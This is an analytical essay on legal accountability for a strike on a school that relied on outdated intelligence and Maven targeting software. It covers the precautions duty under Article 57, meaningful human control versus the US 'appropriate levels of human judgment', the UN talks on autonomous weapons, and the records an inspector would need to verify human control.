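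Orenstein finds that the strike violated distinction on its face, because the building was a school. The United States applies a good-faith qualifier, under which a reasonable belief that a target is lawful satisfies the duty, so the precautions taken still matter in judging whether the belief was reasonable. Orenstein considers the failure to verify the building's status a separate violation of Article 57. The building was fixed, the intelligence was years out of date, and unclassified satellite images showed the school. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) also concludes that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

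The best defence is that feasibility depends on time and resources, and Central Command had an enormous list of targets to prepare. But the United States and Israel chose when the war began, and planners could have left a fixed building for later. CNN later reported that senior officers bypassed warnings about old intelligence, which would weaken the defence further if true. Software can also change what is feasible. Maven can now check target records for inconsistencies, so a commander who skips that check in the next war will find it harder to argue that there was no time.

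The threshold for a war crime is higher. The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, covers *intentionally* directing attacks against civilian objects, and Orenstein thinks an error caused by an old database entry falls well short of that. A warning that the intelligence was old would not prove that anyone knew the building was a school. Supporting the UN's reported view that the attack was probably a war crime would require either evidence of intent or a broader standard. The Yugoslavia tribunal used a broader standard in the Galić case, holding that recklessness could be enough.

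Orenstein also considers command responsibility, which makes a superior liable for subordinates' crimes. He says the superior must have known about the crimes or consciously disregarded clear information about them. The Rome Statute applies that test to civilian superiors, but military commanders can be liable if they "should have known". His conclusion probably still holds, because the doctrine requires a subordinate to have committed a crime, and an honest mistake about a building would not be one.

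He thinks a court-martial for dereliction of duty is more realistic. Prosecutors would have to prove that a person had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and neglected it, but not that the person intended to hit a school. He says the offence covers only uniformed personnel, so it would not apply to a civilian analyst or a software company. It also requires a particular person with a particular duty, which is hard to establish when several agencies each assumed that another had checked.

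Lawfare notes that officials have repeatedly called the strike a mistake, and raises the question of what that means legally. If the officials are right, the mistake largely rebuts the charge of intent but leaves open whether the staff took feasible precautions.

Other lawyers object to treating human error and software as alternative explanations. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* argues that targeting systems shape how staff process intelligence and reach decisions. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) adds that these systems can amplify existing failures. Both arguments are plausible, but neither establishes what Maven displayed before the strike. Article 57 applies to the people who plan and decide on attacks, and choosing software is part of that planning. An officer who relies on a tool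 without finding out whether it checks the age of its data may already have neglected a feasible precaution.

Orenstein calls for an independent, publicly disclosed investigation and writes that this "is the law". The rules he cites support a duty to investigate more than a duty to publish, so the Pentagon could meet its duty to investigate while keeping the findings secret.

### Meaningful human control

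These duties existed long before AI, and people disagree about whether they are enough. The phrase "meaningful human control" came out of the campaign for new rules. Article 36, a British organisation named after the protocol article that requires legal reviews of new weapons, introduced it in 2013, the year the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began. The phrase shifted the debate from how autonomous a machine is to what people must do, and it was vague enough for many governments to support.

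*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, a 2018 paper by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, defines meaningful human control more precisely through two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking means that the system, which can include the people and procedures around the machine, responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. Tracing means that at least one person in the chain of design and use understands what the system can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for its effects.

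The Minab strike looks like a failure of tracking, because the school was an overwhelming reason not to strike, yet it made no difference to the result. Tracing looks weak too, if nobody involved both understood the limits of the data and accepted responsibility for checking them. An officer approved the target, but approval alone satisfies neither condition. By contrast, a ship's automatic defence against incoming missiles could satisfy both without a person approving each shot, if its crew understood it well and switched it on only where no airliners were flying.

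The conditions don't set a pass mark, but an inspector can test tracking by taking 50 old target files and adding to each one a fact that should rule out approval, such as a playground in the newest image. If a headquarters still approves most of them, human reasons are not controlling the outcome, however many people sign the forms. Tracing is harder to test because it depends on what someone understood. An inspector could reasonably start by interviewing that person about how the software fails.

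### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The United States prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", from Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued the first version of the directive in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the US government said that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation. It also argued that a person can exercise judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without controlling it manually.

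The two standards often lead to the same answer. A commander who understands a weapon, limits it to a small area and can switch it off would probably meet both. They differ more when a weapon searches a large area for hours without contact. The US wording could permit this if the commander judged the launch carefully, while many supporters of meaningful control would want someone able to intervene.

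They also differ over who decides. "Appropriate" leaves the level to the Pentagon. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the department as largely unforthcoming about how it applies the directive, so outsiders have little way of knowing what level it has accepted. But commanders and operators must still use these weapons with appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement, according to Garamone's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023).

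The 2023 version of the directive still appears to be in force. The June memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update it. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* adds that the Pentagon must then review the directive every year. The government had published no new version as of late September, according to 谭 (2026), *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a Xinhua account of Washington Post reporting. No replacement had come to light by early December.

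Congress may set its own limits. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep lethal force under human authority. If it becomes law, the Pentagon could not remove that requirement just by rewriting the directive.

### Why the weapons rules miss decision support

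Most of these proposals concern machines that attack by themselves. *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN expert group GGE on LAWS, defines a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". A system must do all three to meet this definition. Maven identifies and ranks targets, but one person approves the target and another fires.

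| System | Directive 3000.09 | UN draft | Law of targeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot boat that chooses a ship and fires | Covered | Covered | Applies |
| Missile that homes in on a ship an operator selected | Covered as semi-autonomous | Probably not covered | Applies |
| Software that ranks buildings for a commander to strike | Not covered | Not covered | Applies to the people using it |

A developer could also exclude a weapon from the definition by adding an approval button, even if the operator had twenty seconds to press it and no useful evidence on the screen.

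A narrow definition is reasonable because decision-support software includes maps, weather forecasts and spreadsheets, and applying weapons rules to all of it would be unworkable. A better boundary would be the software's effect on an attack. Software that nominates targets, ranks them or estimates civilian harm deserves testing and legal review before use. Article 36 of the protocol already requires reviews of new weapons and of new "means or method of warfare", but lawyers disagree about whether that includes targeting software.

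The general position of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is that decision-support tools should help people apply the law without replacing their judgment. The ICRC (2026) wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly, and would restrict the rest to attacking objects that are military by nature. A tank is military by nature, whereas a house becomes a military objective only through its location, purpose or use. The restriction would leave people to decide the cases that depend most on context.

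Governments have started to discuss military AI more broadly. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, dates the growth in attention to 2023, when the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy. The declaration explicitly includes decision-support systems, but it is not legally binding. States that endorse it agree to train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. They also agree that senior officials should oversee high-consequence uses.

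The declaration's text fits Maven better than the directive's does, but its practical effect is doubtful because it has no inspectors or penalties and American interest seems to have faded. CFR's *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* refers to the capacity-building work "previously done" under the declaration and suggests that a separate series of international summits could take over some of it. At the latest of those summits, in February 2026, 35 of 85 countries signed a declaration on responsible military AI, but the United States and China did not, according to Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit*.

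The United States has also reversed its position at the UN General Assembly, where it supported a resolution on military AI in 2024 but opposed the next one, which authorised a three-day exchange of views in 2026. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* lists Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia as the other opponents.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

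The main negotiations take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any member can block a proposal. A group of government experts held 30 days of formal meetings from 2024 to 2026 to work out what a new agreement might contain. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the group's last two sessions as 2–6 March and 31 August–4 September 2026.

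The December 2025 draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". States were to limit the types of target, duration, area and number of attacks, make sure people could deactivate a weapon in time, and have a human assess the legal obligations. Another passage told states what they should do before and during deployment:

> Implement measures to prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias.

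The sentence does not define automation bias or specify any measures, and it comes under the word "should", so it would not be binding. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the March session, asked for that whole part of the draft to become legally binding. Even a binding version would have applied only to autonomous weapons. The draft left out decision-support software, although automation bias is at least as likely when an officer approves a list from such software.

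An August version was more demanding, with requirements for predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability that the ICRC supported. On the last day of the September session, American and Russian diplomats pushed through large cuts in a closed meeting with the UN's cameras off, according to 谭. They removed a reference to ethics, the requirements for predictable and reliable operation, and a requirement for people to review AI-identified targets before a strike. Each country had about ten lawyers working on the text, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up. It is unclear from these accounts whether the sentence on automation bias survived.

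The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September. The following week, the group's chair called the agreed elements "a monumental result", according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute, but still wanted to base a treaty on the text. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own methods of control. In another United Nations transcript, Türkiye put on record that the references to "control and human judgment" created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control.

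Governments can all accept the phrase partly because they interpret it differently. An inspector could not use it to decide whether a three-minute review was long enough.

The review conference in November was supposed to decide what came next. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that, early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By two o'clock on the final night, the proposal had been reduced to negotiating "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both had been removed by half past three. On Saturday 21 November, the conference agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling whether it would be binding.

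Reports differ on who was to blame. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to both American and Russian opposition. Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) says that Russia blocked formal negotiations. Løvold, who favours a treaty, holds both countries responsible for weakening the text, but he describes only Russia refusing the word "negotiate" in the last hours. Without that refusal, the conference might have agreed to negotiate, though the result could still have been non-binding.

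The 128 member countries will keep talking until 2028, according to Stanciuc. Supporters of a treaty could instead negotiate one outside the convention, where a single country could not veto it. Such a treaty would bind only the countries that joined, and would probably start without those whose weapons matter most.

### Three people in a ten-person office

Without a new treaty, compliance depends mainly on existing law and each country's own oversight. In the Pentagon, part of that oversight falls to the responsible-AI office. A Government Accountability Office audit, which Oliverio reported in October, found that only three of the office's ten posts were filled in February 2026.

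The staffing figure was eight months old when the audit appeared, and the office may have hired people since. The figure also does not show that the Pentagon broke the law, because the people who plan and order an attack are responsible for verifying the target. But three people could hardly examine how commands across the world use AI. Until the office grows, legal advisers inside the commands will do most of the checking, and they report to the officers whose decisions they review.

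### Records of human control

A signature proves that somebody approved a strike. To find out whether that person controlled it, an inspector needs to establish four things.

| What to establish | Useful records | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| What the person saw | The screen as it was, with the software version and the date of each image | Only the current database entry survives |
| What the person knew | Training, known error rates, orders, warnings sent | Nobody had told the officer what the software does not check |
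| What the person questioned | Requests for evidence, objections, the answers received | The reason for approval matches the machine's text word for word |
| What the person could have stopped | Authority to refuse, time before launch, means of aborting | Approval came after the last point at which anyone could cancel |

The first record has to be a copy made at the time of the decision. If an analyst corrects a database after a strike, the corrected entry no longer shows what the officers saw. The copy should also mark any text that software wrote. Otherwise an inspector could mistake an automated legal justification for an officer's own reasoning.

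Knowledge is harder to record, because an officer can attend a course without understanding it. The command can at least keep a record of what it told staff about the software's limits and ask them to explain those limits in exercises. Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated files, which it did not do. A record of that expectation would have exposed the misunderstanding before the war.

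To show that questioning took place, an officer needs to write only a sentence or two on the main doubt and how the staff resolved it. Long forms would encourage people to paste in standard phrases. The legal adviser should separately record what evidence they examined, since an adviser who saw only the target's label can't confirm that the label was right.

A person responsible for stopping an attack has to be able to do so while there is still time. Recent versions of the Tomahawk can receive a new target in flight, so an inspector would want to know whether anyone was watching the missiles that hit the school and had the authority and means to divert them. Exercise records would also help, because an abort procedure is a weak safeguard if staff have never managed to cancel a strike in the time available.

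Commanders have a reason to get rid of records that might incriminate them. The system should therefore save most of these records automatically and send a copy to an office outside the command, where cleared inspectors can read it even if the public can't. That office should keep the copies for at least as long as a prosecution might take.

An officer may see the right evidence, have time to question it, be able to stop the attack, and still approve a terrible strike. If complete records show this, there was real human control, and the legal question is whether a reasonable commander could have made the same decision.
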